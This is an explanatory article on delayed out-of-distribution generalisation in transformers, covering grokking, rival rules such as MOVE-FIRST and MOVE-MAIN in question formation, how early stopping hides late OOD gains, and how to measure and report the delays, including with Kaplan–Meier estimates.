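# Delayed Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Transformers

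## How training, validation and shifted-data accuracy come apart

Researchers have observed delayed out-of-distribution generalisation in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A network learns to answer its training examples, and new examples of the same kind, almost perfectly, but still fails on examples that differ from them in some systematic way. After much more training on the same data, it starts to get those right too. Much of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, such as turning statements into questions or chaining two facts together, because these let the experimenter control exactly what the network has seen.

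The pattern shows up only when all three accuracies are plotted over the same training run. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples the network trains on. Validation accuracy is the share on held-out examples from the same process as the training set, which are called in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on examples from a process that differs from the training process in a stated way.

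Two delays separate the curves. The ID delay is the time between the network fitting its training set and reaching a chosen accuracy, say 99%, on the ID validation examples. The OOD delay is the time from then until it reaches the same accuracy on the OOD examples. A network can show either delay without the other, and explaining one doesn't necessarily explain the other.

### What happens in a training run

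A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It represents each token as a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position, because attention, the central operation, does not account for order on its own. Attention updates each position with a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the content. A small network then processes each position separately. Attention and this network make up one layer, or block, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a stack of such blocks as the architecture underlying every language model.

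Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control all of these operations. In one training step, the network makes predictions on a batch, the set of examples used in one training iteration (Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*). An optimiser then slightly adjusts every weight in a direction that should reduce the error. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so the number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size.

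The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. For $D$ training examples, where $p(y_i^*\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for input $x_i$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log p(y_i^*\mid x_i).$$

Training loss can keep falling after training accuracy has reached 100%, because loss also depends on how much probability the network gives the correct answer. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as right, but the loss on that example is about 0.51 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that training then continues to raise the scores behind the correct answers, which makes the network more confident. The weights therefore keep changing while training accuracy stays constant, so the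 network's behaviour can still change late in training.

Two training runs with identical data and settings can still end differently because each involves random choices. A number called the seed fixes these choices. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used the seed to set the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

### Ordinary grokking: the ID delay

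In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the ID delay in small transformers and named it grokking. The networks had to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic and algebraic operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where $x/y=z$ means that $z$ times $y$ leaves the remainder $x$ on division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves the remainder 1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits, so it can learn about arithmetic only from the equations in which the symbols occur together.

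In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on the same task, using half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and the rest for validation. With 512 problems per step, an epoch took about nine steps. Training accuracy reached 99% in under 1,000 steps, or roughly 110 epochs. Validation accuracy stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then climbed steeply and reached 99% after about 79,000 steps, or roughly 8,700 epochs. They measured accuracy only every 1,000 steps, so these step counts are no more precise than that.

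The figure of 79,000 steps depends on the random seed and training settings as well as the task, modular division. At the same settings, the median across eight seeds was 98,000 steps. Those runs used weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, the median rose to 1.255 million. Power and colleagues had also switched weight decay off for their best-known example, on the same task, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. That example needed close to a million steps.

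The delay also depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained on varying shares of the entries in a different table, which combined rearrangements of five objects. When the share was around 25–30%, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together.

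Grokking is not limited to transformers. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and that the choice of training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. They regard grokking as a consequence of specific training conditions, which seems right given how much the step counts above change when one setting changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking by the gap between the time a model reaches near-perfect training accuracy and the much later time it reaches near-perfect test accuracy, so a high final score without that gap does not count as grokking.

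### Memorising and generalising circuits

A network can answer every problem in one half of a table correctly and do very badly on the other half. A common explanation is that it can produce correct training answers in two ways. Varma and colleagues use the word "circuit" loosely for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into output scores. A memorising circuit maps individual training inputs directly to stored answers. For the modular division run, it would amount to a lookup table with 4,656 entries, useless for any problem outside it. A generalising circuit applies a rule that also holds beyond the training examples, in this case something equivalent to division modulo 97.

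The memorising and generalising circuits both achieve perfect accuracy on the training set, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. According to Varma and colleagues, the memorising circuit forms quickly while the generalising circuit forms slowly, and further training strengthens the generalising circuit and weakens the memorising one. The two can coexist at different strengths, and the validation curve reflects the balance between them.

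A late jump in accuracy is only indirect evidence about which circuit has formed, and establishing that requires looking inside the network. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers that had to chain two facts, where the intended mechanism first finds the entity that links them. One training set-up produced a curve with the familiar grokking shape, but the network did not reach its answers by correctly recovering the linking entity.

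### Two rules that agree on every validation example

An out-of-distribution delay cannot occur on the modular arithmetic table, because the training and validation halves together contain every possible problem, so a network that solves both has solved them all. In language, by contrast, two rules can agree on every sentence in the training and validation sets but give different results on a sentence of another type.

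McCoy, Frank and Linzen designed an experiment around this possibility in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) and extended it in a 2020 paper. The task is to turn an English statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The MOVE-FIRST rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The MOVE-MAIN rule, which English requires, moves the main verb's auxiliary, so it depends on the sentence's structure. The examples below come from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which uses the same design with transformers.

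| Statement | MOVE-FIRST gives | MOVE-MAIN gives |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the unicorn sentence that separates the rules, a relative clause ("who doesn't sing") sits between the subject and its verb and has its own auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues excluded questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject from the training set. The network is also trained to copy some statements unchanged, with a final token indicating which task applies, and these copying examples do include relative clauses on subjects. Without them, McCoy and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper, a network could justifiably learn that subjects never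 take relative clauses, and its failure on the test would be hard to interpret. With them, the network has seen both the sentence type and the question task in training, and the test requires it to combine the two for the first time.

As Qin and colleagues explain, a network that consistently applies either rule scores 100% on the ID examples. On the OOD examples, MOVE-FIRST scores 0% and MOVE-MAIN scores 100%. Validation accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the two rules a network follows. A network could switch between them during training without any change in its validation accuracy, which is how an OOD delay can arise.

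MOVE-FIRST is the wrong rule for English, but it is a rule and not a lookup table of memorised answers. It covers any number of sentences the network has never met, and it generalises perfectly as measured on the validation set. The usual terminology obscures this distinction. For example, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the early state, with high ID and low OOD accuracy, as memorisation. Moving from stored answers to a rule is a different change from moving from one rule to another, and there is no reason to assume that the two take the same time or respond to the same settings.

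The networks that McCoy and colleagues trained rarely produced the whole OOD question correctly, so the 2020 paper scores only the first word, which is enough to show which auxiliary moved. It excludes sentences whose two auxiliaries are identical, and also those in which one is singular and the other plural, because agreement with the subject would then reveal the correct auxiliary. For most of the models, more than 98% of the outputs began with one of the two candidate auxiliaries, so a low score means that the network followed MOVE-FIRST rather than producing noise.

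In these experiments, the ID score was a poor guide to accuracy on the withheld questions. Three types of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time, had the same kind of attention mechanism and a median accuracy of 100% on ordinary test sentences. Their median first-word accuracies on the withheld questions were 64%, 17% and 1%. Within the type that scored 64%, accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds. A second task with the same design requires the network to put a past-tense verb into the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with the zebra, but a rule based on the nearest noun gives "swim".

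McCoy and colleagues tested recurrent and tree-structured networks, not transformers, and reported only their final accuracy, so their results demonstrate the ambiguity but don't show whether generalisation was delayed. Murty and colleagues found evidence of a delay when they kept training transformers on the same tasks and saw OOD accuracy rise long after ID accuracy had levelled off. They named this structural grokking.

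### Out of which distribution?

The label "OOD" means little until someone specifies the shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs from that of the training data. The survey separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not, from semantic shift, where the relation between input and answer changes. Delayed generalisation concerns covariate shift, because if the right answers had changed, there would be no reason to expect more training on the old data to help. Even covariate shift is a broad category. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in its own field, where the OOD label alone does not identify which part of the environment changed.

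Work on transformers uses at least three kinds of covariate shift:

- **New structure.** The withheld questions are one case. Murty and colleagues also use strings of nested brackets, and describe the structure of a string by writing 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for each closing one. By that measure "([])" and "[()]" are both 1100, while "()[]" is 1010. The OOD test contains only patterns that are absent from the training set.
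- **New combinations of known facts.** Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give the example of Barack's wife being Michelle and Michelle being born in 1964, from which a network should be able to produce the birth year of Barack's wife. They split a set of artificial facts 95 to 5. The network trains on every single fact, but on two-fact chains only from the 95% group. Unseen chains from that group form the ID test. Chains from the 5% group form the OOD test: the network has met each fact alone and never in combination. Success here is systematic generalisation.
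- **Greater length.** Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, define length generalisation as good performance on context lengths unseen in training.

The boundaries between types of generalisation are not always sharp. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) train networks on chains of, for instance, up to five facts and test them on ten. The input does get longer, but they distinguish this from length generalisation because they want to measure how many times in a row the network can apply a rule to facts stored in its weights. On the simpler test with new two-fact chains, they observed both delays in a single run, with training accuracy rising first, ID accuracy much later and OOD accuracy last.

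Success under one shift does not reliably predict success under another. For example, a network that has settled on MOVE-FIRST and can handle long inputs will form every question correctly from statements longer than any in its training set, as long as the extra words all come after the main auxiliary. But it will get every question wrong if the added material is a short relative clause on the subject.

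## Why validation accuracy misses the delay, and how to measure it

Many experimenters use early stopping, which ends a training run once a validation score stops improving. If the validation examples are ID, early stopping ends training at about the point where an OOD delay begins. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *The Devil is in the Detail* how much this can reduce accuracy.

One of their datasets was COGS, which Kim and Linzen had published a year earlier. The task is to translate an English sentence such as "The puppy slept" into a logical formula. COGS has 24,155 training sentences, 3,000 ID validation sentences and 21,000 test sentences that differ systematically from the training ones. The researchers call this OOD test set the generalisation split. Kim and Linzen had reported 35% accuracy on it, using a procedure that checked the validation score every 500 steps and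 stopped training after five checks without improvement.

Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else. OOD accuracy rose to 65%, a gain of 30 points from longer training alone. It reached 81% after they also changed the scaling of the network's input vectors, fixed the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and removed label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain.

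In their own code, they trained for a fixed 50,000 steps with three ways of scaling the inputs. All three versions scored 100% on the ID validation set, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation split. In some cases, the checkpoint (saved copy of the network) that early stopping would have picked had less than half the final OOD accuracy.

The published baseline was also very sensitive to the seed. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 in the original code, with early stopping on, cut the final accuracy to 2.5%. One plausible reason is that the runs ended while OOD accuracy was still changing, so a small difference in timing made a large difference to the score.

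None of these COGS runs came near 99% OOD accuracy, and Csordás and colleagues did not measure how long any delay lasted. Their result is evidence that OOD accuracy can keep rising after ID accuracy has reached its maximum, which is weaker than evidence of a sudden late jump.

### Why OOD loss and OOD accuracy can rise together

Tracking the loss on OOD examples would not have solved the problem, because OOD loss and OOD accuracy both rose during training on COGS and on a dataset of questions to translate into database queries.

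To find out why, Csordás and colleagues measured the loss on each test example in the database task. They called an example "good" if the network got it exactly right at any point in training, and "bad" otherwise. The loss fell towards zero on the good examples but rose by a larger amount on the bad ones.

Suppose an OOD test has ten questions. Early in training, the network gets three right, giving each correct answer a probability of 0.6, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on each of the other seven. The average loss is 1.77. Later it gets six right with a probability of 0.99 each, but on the other four it puts nearly all the probability on wrong answers, leaving only 0.0001 for each correct one. Accuracy has doubled from 30% to 60%, but the loss has also roughly doubled, to 3.69, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would select the less accurate one.

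### Choosing a model without an OOD validation set

ID validation accuracy may not help an experimenter choose between models. Csordás and colleagues tested four transformer designs on navigation commands longer than those in training. All four had 100% ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 21% to 100%. If the experimenter instead picks the model with the best OOD test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on new OOD examples.

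COGS has no OOD validation set, so Csordás and colleagues had to study the test set itself. They suggest that future datasets include both a validation set and a harder test set for the shifted distribution. Where that is impractical, researchers could develop on some datasets and test on others that pose the same kind of problem. The database-query dataset does include OOD validation examples, but its creators argued that researchers should tune their settings on ID data only. They have a case, since tuning on OOD examples lets information about the shift leak into the choice of model.

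The dilemma is milder for an experimenter who only wants to measure a delay. They need to measure OOD accuracy throughout the run, but they don't have to base any choices on it, because they can fix the length of training in advance and report the whole curve.

### Three crossing times

Let $A_{\text{train}}(t)$, $A_{\text{ID}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{OOD}}(t)$ be the three accuracies after $t$ training steps, and let $\tau$ be the chosen threshold, such as 0.99. The first-crossing time of each curve is

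$$t_S(\tau)=\min\{t : A_S(t)\ge\tau\},\qquad S\in\{\text{train},\text{ID},\text{OOD}\}.$$

The two delays are the gaps between these times:

$$\Delta_{\text{ID}}=t_{\text{ID}}-t_{\text{train}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{OOD}}=t_{\text{OOD}}-t_{\text{ID}}.$$

The corresponding ratios are $t_{\text{ID}}/t_{\text{train}}$ and $t_{\text{OOD}}/t_{\text{ID}}$. A difference measures the extra training in steps, while a ratio expresses the later crossing time as a multiple of the earlier one. If one network crosses the ID and OOD thresholds at 10,000 and 60,000 steps and another at 1,000 and 51,000, both have an OOD delay of 50,000 steps, but their ratios are 6 and 51. A change that makes a network learn everything twice as fast halves the difference but doesn't change the ratio.

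Ratios are unreliable when the earlier crossing happens very early in training. In the modular division run of Sheppard and colleagues, the ID delay is known fairly precisely, to between 77,000 and 79,000 steps. But the ratio could be about 78 or 780, depending on whether training accuracy crossed 99% at step 1,000 or step 100.

Researchers do not always use the same threshold for every curve. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99% for training accuracy and 98% for validation accuracy, sets negative delays to zero and takes the smallest delay among ten seeds. The smallest delay suits the paper's aim of finding the smallest model for which every seed shows a delay, but it isn't a typical delay. For an OOD delay, setting negative values to zero would also hide cases where the network learned the OOD examples first.

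The definition of a correct answer also matters. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) applies a 98% threshold to two tasks, counting whole output sequences in one and single tokens in the other. The first standard is much stricter. If a network gets each token right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 20-token answer entirely right only 67% of the time.

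A fixed threshold can also be too high for any run to reach. At $\tau=0.99$, no COGS run has an OOD crossing time. To compare how fast different designs learned, Csordás and colleagues instead measured how long each took to reach 80% of its own final accuracy. This time is always defined, but it depends on when the run ended, and for a network that finishes at 10% accuracy, it is only the time taken to reach 8%.

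### How one curve gives several delays

Take an invented run in which ID accuracy jumps from near zero to 100% at 10,000 steps, so that $t_{\text{ID}}$ is the same for any threshold. The experimenter then measures OOD accuracy every 10,000 steps:

| Steps | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 40% | 96% | 71% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

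The OOD delay could be anything from 20,000 to 70,000 steps:

| Rule | $t_{\text{OOD}}$ | OOD delay |
|---|---|---|
| First time at 95% | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| First time at 95%, measuring only every 20,000 steps | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| At 90% or more for three measurements in a row | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| At 95% or more for three measurements in a row | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| First time at 99% | 80,000 | 70,000 |

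The choice of threshold matters less when the curve is steep. It made little difference in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026). Kataria trained small feed-forward networks, which have no attention, on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished without breaking down, 301 counted as grokked at a threshold of 85% and 287 at 99%. The estimated effect of the amount of training data was also similar across thresholds. But these are ID curves, which tend to rise steeply in modular arithmetic. An OOD curve that climbs gradually or wavers, like the invented one, is far more sensitive to the threshold.

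Requiring accuracy to stay above the threshold helps exclude lucky or brief crossings. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking* requires three consecutive measurements above the threshold, because accuracy swings rapidly across it at high learning rates. A network that meets this requirement may still be inaccurate at the end of training.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, found that one network can reach an accuracy threshold sooner while another finishes with higher accuracy. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition, comparing a baseline with a version that, among other changes, rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length. They ran each version 25 times for 50,000 epochs, and all 50 runs crossed 95% ID accuracy at some point.

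| | Baseline | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean first crossing | 18,368 epochs | 1,608 epochs |
| Runs that later fell to 95% or below | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Runs above 95% at the end | 23 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The modified version was much faster and relapsed less often, but fewer of its runs ended above the threshold. Hampton and colleagues specified the first crossing as their outcome before the experiment. They looked at relapses only after noticing the pattern at the end, so they treat that comparison as exploratory and recommend that future studies specify both outcomes in advance. A count of relapses also doesn't reflect their depth, but the curve's total variation, the sum of all its ups and downs, does.

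### Steps, epochs and compute

A delay in steps can be converted into other units:

$$\text{examples}=\text{steps}\times B,\qquad \text{epochs}=\frac{\text{steps}\times B}{D},\qquad \text{compute}=\text{steps}\times C,$$

where $B$ is the number of examples per step, $D$ the size of the training set and $C$ the computation in one step. Within a single run with a constant batch size, these units are proportional to each other, so the ratio $t_{\text{OOD}}/t_{\text{ID}}$ is the same in all of them. Between runs the choice can change the conclusion. If an experimenter doubles the training set and the delay in steps stays the same, the delay in epochs halves.

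In Kataria's results, whether a wider network generalises sooner depends on whether the delay is measured in steps or compute. According to the fitted formula, doubling the width reduces the number of steps needed by a factor of about 1.2. But each step takes roughly four times as much computation, so the total compute more than triples.

Wall-clock time depends on the hardware and software too. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that a representative run of a transformer with about 12,000 weights took 67 seconds on an ordinary CPU and 162 seconds on a high-end GPU, which has no speed advantage for a network that small. Wall-clock time is useful for planning an experiment, but readers can work out the other measures from the number of steps, $B$, $D$ and the model size.

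### Runs that never cross

Some runs end before OOD accuracy reaches the threshold. Statisticians call such a run censored because its crossing time is known only to be later than the end of the run. Leaving these runs out makes the delay look shorter than it is.

In an invented example, ten runs with different seeds all reach the ID threshold at 10,000 steps. In six of them, OOD accuracy crosses the threshold at 60,000, 80,000, 110,000, 150,000, 210,000 and 270,000 steps. In the other four, it still hasn't crossed when training ends at 300,000 steps.

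The six networks that crossed took about 147,000 steps on average. But only three of the ten networks had crossed by then, so this mean is a poor description of what a new seed would probably do.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses all ten. It estimates the share of runs that have still not crossed by time $t$:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which at least one run crosses, $d_i$ is the number of runs that cross at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still training just before $t_i$ that have not yet crossed. At 60,000 steps one run in ten crosses, which leaves a share of 0.9. At 80,000 steps one of the remaining nine crosses, so the share falls to $0.9\times 8/9=0.8$. The share reaches 0.5 at 210,000 steps, which is the Kaplan–Meier median. Subtracting the 10,000 steps of ID training gives a median OOD delay of 200,000 steps.

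When every unfinished run stops at the same budget, this amounts to ranking the unfinished runs last and finding the time by which half of all runs have crossed. The formula is more useful when runs end at different times. If one of the four unsuccessful runs had crashed at 100,000 steps, it would count among those still going at 60,000 and 80,000 steps and then drop out of $n_i$. This works only if runs stop for reasons unrelated to how close they were to crossing, so cancelling runs that look hopeless will bias the estimate.

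Now suppose that the experimenter could afford only 160,000 steps. The networks behave exactly as before, but the summary changes:

| | Budget 160,000 | Budget 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that crossed | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean crossing time of the successes | 100,000 | about 147,000 |
| Kaplan–Meier median | not reached | 210,000 |
| Restricted mean | 136,000 | 208,000 |

With the smaller budget, the mean crossing time of the successful runs falls by about a third, but only because it now excludes the slow runs. The Kaplan–Meier median is correctly reported as "not reached", since fewer than half the runs have crossed the threshold.

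The restricted mean in the last row averages over all seeds, counting each unfinished run as the full budget. It can always be computed and compares methods fairly if they had the same budget, but it depends on the budget and understates the true mean. Hampton and colleagues report it alongside the mean of the successful runs. In their one-layer baseline, only 8 of 25 runs crossed within 50,000 epochs. The mean of those eight was 37,350 epochs, and the restricted mean was 45,952.

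Excluding unfinished runs can also change which method looks faster. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained feed-forward networks of different depths on modular addition, with five seeds each and a budget of 400,000 steps. They leave seeds that "did not grok" out of the mean delay, but they report how many there were and list the result for each seed, so a reader can calculate the median over all five:

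| Depth | ID delays of the successful seeds (steps) | Unfinished | Mean of successes | Median over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 | 1 | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| 8 layers | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 | 2 | 33,333 | 48,000 |

The eight-layer networks generalise more than twice as fast by the mean, but the two-layer networks are faster by the median over all the seeds. The deeper networks appear faster by the mean because it includes one slow success from the two-layer group but leaves out two failures from the eight-layer group. Five seeds per depth are too few to establish which depth generalises faster, and the deeper networks also differed in width and other parts of their design.

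Some studies select their runs much more strictly. For one of its tasks, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) keeps only the 24 of 508 runs that have a long plateau, a sharp rise and high final accuracy. That is reasonable for a close study of clean transitions, but those 24 runs can't be used to estimate how long the delay usually is or how often it occurs.

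### Tasks small enough to check completely

A censored run does not show whether the network would have crossed with more training or never could have. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, addresses this with fully enumerable tasks, which have so few possible inputs that the experimenter can check every one at every measurement. Adding two digits modulo 10, for instance, has only 100 possible inputs. Accuracy over all inputs has no sampling error, and Ootani can calculate how well any learner could be expected to do given the training examples.

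In one experiment, Ootani withheld entire rows of the addition table, so certain digits never appeared in training as one of the two numbers. For the class of rules considered, the training examples do not determine the answers in those rows. The ceiling, meaning the best expected accuracy on the 30 test inputs, is 100% with no missing rows, 71% with one, 43% with two and 14% with three. None of the 144 runs, which used transformers with 12,000 to 50 million weights, exceeded its ceiling by more than chance would explain. If the ceiling is 43%, more training won't bring a run to 99%, so a run that hasn't reached 99% should not be counted as delayed.

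Such a ceiling depends on which rules the experimenter allows. If the experimenter allows both MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN, and a network ends up with MOVE-MAIN, something beyond the training examples must have led it to that rule.

Ootani also preregistered the study, recording the predictions, settings and success criteria in a dated document before starting the runs. This matters when measuring delays because researchers could otherwise choose the threshold, budget and summary statistic afterwards to get a flattering result. One of the three main predictions was that an intermediate amount of weight decay would work best, as it had in Ootani's earlier work. It did not, even in networks of the original size.

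The same study shows how much a result can depend on the training budget. In one version of the addition task, the two numbers use conflicting symbol codes, so the same symbol can stand for different digits on the left and right. Seven of the 12 smallest networks learned this version within the budget of 15,000 epochs, with a Kaplan–Meier median of 14,200. With a budget of 14,000, the study could not have reported a median. None of the 12 largest networks succeeded, and only one did when Ootani tripled their budget, which makes it less likely that the original budget was just slightly too short.

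Small test sets can make a run's best accuracy misleadingly high. When Ootani compared each run's ceiling with its best accuracy instead of its final accuracy, four runs seemed to exceed the ceiling, which is impossible. With about 150 measurements on 30 test inputs, at least one is likely to be high by chance. The time at which accuracy first crosses a threshold has the same weakness, so Ootani counts a crossing only if two measurements in a row are above the threshold.

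These methods only work when the task is small enough to list in full and the experimenter controls what the network sees. In language-model pretraining, researchers instead have to group test items by what the model has already seen. They can then shuffle the group labels to check whether a difference between groups could be due to chance.

### Two audits of grokking measurements

*Small Enough to Know Everything* builds on two earlier audits. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani trained each seed twice, using a different number of processor threads each time. The thread count changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the tiny rounding errors. Of 300 seeds, 49 switched between success and failure, but the total number of successes was similar (74 and 81). Moving from CPU to GPU switched 19 of 100 seeds, with totals of 86 and 85.

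Runs with the same seed can therefore end differently, so comparing single runs is nearly worthless in this setting. Ootani at first saw what looked like a large effect of the GPU, with a success rate of 45% against 95%, but it disappeared in the larger comparison with matched seeds. These networks are tiny, and nobody knows whether rounding errors matter as much in large ones.

The other audit concerns measurements of a network's internals at the moment of grokking. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the table of number vectors that a network learns, which is roughly how many independent directions the vectors use. In feed-forward networks, the effective rank at grokking was three to five times its value after long further training. In a transformer, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high.

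In one comparison, two settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking, but after further training these fell to about 42 and 12. Measuring only at the crossing would have missed this difference. In some runs the rank levelled off and later dropped again, so Truong also checks that the supposed final value has stopped changing. The crossing time marks a change in behaviour, but the network's internal structure may take at least another 10,000 steps to settle.

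### What a report of a delay should state

- How the OOD examples differ from the training examples, and whether a correct answer means a token, a first word or the whole output.
- The threshold for each curve, the spacing of the measurements and how long accuracy had to stay above the threshold.
- $t_{\text{train}}$, $t_{\text{ID}}$ and $t_{\text{OOD}}$ for every seed, in steps, with the batch size, training-set size and model size.
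- The training budget, the number of seeds that crossed and the reason for leaving out any run.
- A median that includes the unfinished runs, or a restricted mean with its time limit.
- The number of runs that later fell below the threshold, and the accuracy of every run at the end.
- Which of these choices the experimenters made before they saw the results.

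## The late switch from word-order rules to sentence structure

Early experiments suggested that transformers learn word-order rules such as MOVE-FIRST whenever the training examples allow it. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) trained three-layer transformers on question formation with ten different seeds. The networks handled ordinary questions well, but on the question type withheld from training their median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, lower than any recurrent network's in the study. The transformers also tended to follow word-order rules on three other tasks, including tense inflection. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion. Its one-layer transformers averaged 7% on the withheld English questions, and 12-layer networks with randomised weights also relied mainly on word order.

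In 2023, Murty and colleagues trained transformers on question formation and tense inflection for much longer and got a very different result. Several networks ended with close to 100% OOD accuracy after a late rise that the team named structural grokking.

### Three tasks and a long training run

The third task in the study used strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. The network read the beginning of a string and predicted the next symbol. Murty and colleagues scored it only on closing brackets at least ten symbols away from their opening bracket, and checked whether it ranked the correct type above the other 19.

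| | Question formation | Tense inflection | Nested brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| ID validation examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| OOD test examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Training steps | 300,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| What has to be correct | First word of the question | Form of the main verb | Type of closing bracket |

The experiments used networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten seeds at each depth. At the best depth, OOD accuracy rose late in training on all three tasks. With early stopping, mean OOD accuracy would have been under 40% on question formation and under 50% on tense inflection. By the end of training, it was approaching 90% and 80% respectively.

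These figures come from the most successful depth, so they show what such networks can do rather than what a typical one will do. They are also averages over ten seeds, so they don't show how each network improved. The average can climb gradually whether every network improves gradually or each one jumps suddenly at a different time. Similarly, a final mean of 80% could come from ten networks at 80%, or from eight at 100% and two at zero.

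*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran et al., 2024) found the same delay on five tasks, with five seeds each. Mean OOD accuracy on question formation and tense inflection was lower, at roughly 75%, though some seeds reached 100%.

### Why the earlier transformers failed

Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too early and using networks with too few or too many layers. The earlier studies used one to three layers or twelve, and Murty and colleagues' networks did best in between. In their runs, stopping early would have cut the mean score on question formation by more than half. But the earlier studies also differed in what they trained the networks to predict.

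Petty and Frank used sequence-to-sequence networks, as did Mueller and colleagues. In these networks, one part reads the statement and another produces the question, and the loss counts only the words of the question. Murty and colleagues used language models, which must also predict every word of the statement.

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training sequence-to-sequence networks on question formation for the full 300,000 steps, at seven depths from 2 to 16 layers. No depth came close to the language models' average of 76%, and no seed generalised perfectly. The earlier networks would therefore probably not have generalised well even with more training and a better choice of depth, at least within 300,000 steps. The 2023 result refutes the general claim that transformers learn only word-order rules, but early stopping explains at best part of why the earlier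 networks learned them.

A sequence-to-sequence network also differs from a language model in architecture. To separate the effects of architecture and training objective, Ahuja and colleagues used the language-model architecture but counted only the loss on the question. With 12 layers, these networks averaged 60%, and three of the five seeds generalised perfectly. Networks can therefore generalise without being trained to predict the statement, but predicting it gave the most consistent results across the five tasks.

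Ahuja and colleagues suggest that simplicity explains this. If a network only has to choose the first word of a question, moving the first auxiliary is a very simple rule. But if it has to predict every word, a single description of phrase structure can help with many of the predictions.

One test on subject–verb agreement compared two grammars that cover the same 120 types of training sentence. The phrase-structure grammar needed 38 rules, while the word-order grammar needed 63. The phrase-structure grammar also scored better on a Bayesian measure that combines simplicity with fit to the data, and transformers trained on these sentences followed phrase structure. This only indirectly supports the idea that transformers favour the simpler grammar, because a grammar with fewer rules isn't necessarily easier for a transformer to learn.

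### What a high OOD score shows

The score of nearly 90% on question formation counts only the first word of each question. A network that seems to follow sentence structure when judged by the first word can seem to follow word order when judged by the complete question. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained transformers with about 200,000 weights and stopped at convergence. On the withheld questions, these networks gave more probability to the correct first word than to the one MOVE-FIRST would choose, but when complete questions were compared, they gave more probability to the MOVE-FIRST version.

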